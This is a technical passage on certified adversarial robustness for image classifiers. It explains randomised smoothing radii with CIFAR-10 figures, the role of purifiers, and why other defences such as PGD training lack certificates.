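Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If the classifier outputs that label with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation with an L2 length below

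$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the guaranteed radius is 0.58, enough to cover the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Covering every L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 would need a radius of 1.74. With $\sigma=1$, a probability of 96% would be enough, but noise that strong would obscure most of an image whose values run from 0 to 1. The defender also has to estimate $p$ from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty, and each prediction takes many runs of the classifier.

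The proof holds for any classifier, including one that contains a purifier. The system adds noise, the purifier removes it and the classifier labels the result. A better purifier keeps $p$ high at a larger $\sigma$, which is how diffusion models can improve certified robustness. A denoiser trained with a discriminator could also serve as the purifier, but the discriminator would help only if it made the labels of noisy images more consistent.

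None of the other defences compared here has a certificate. PGD training does not give one, because the bound on the error rate requires the true worst-case loss and PGD finds only a lower value. The GanDef proof assumes unlimited capacity. PurSAMERE's theorem shows that, under idealised conditions, its search finds a local peak of the probability density as the noise shrinks. However, an attacker may be able to move an image close enough to a peak of another class for the search to end there.
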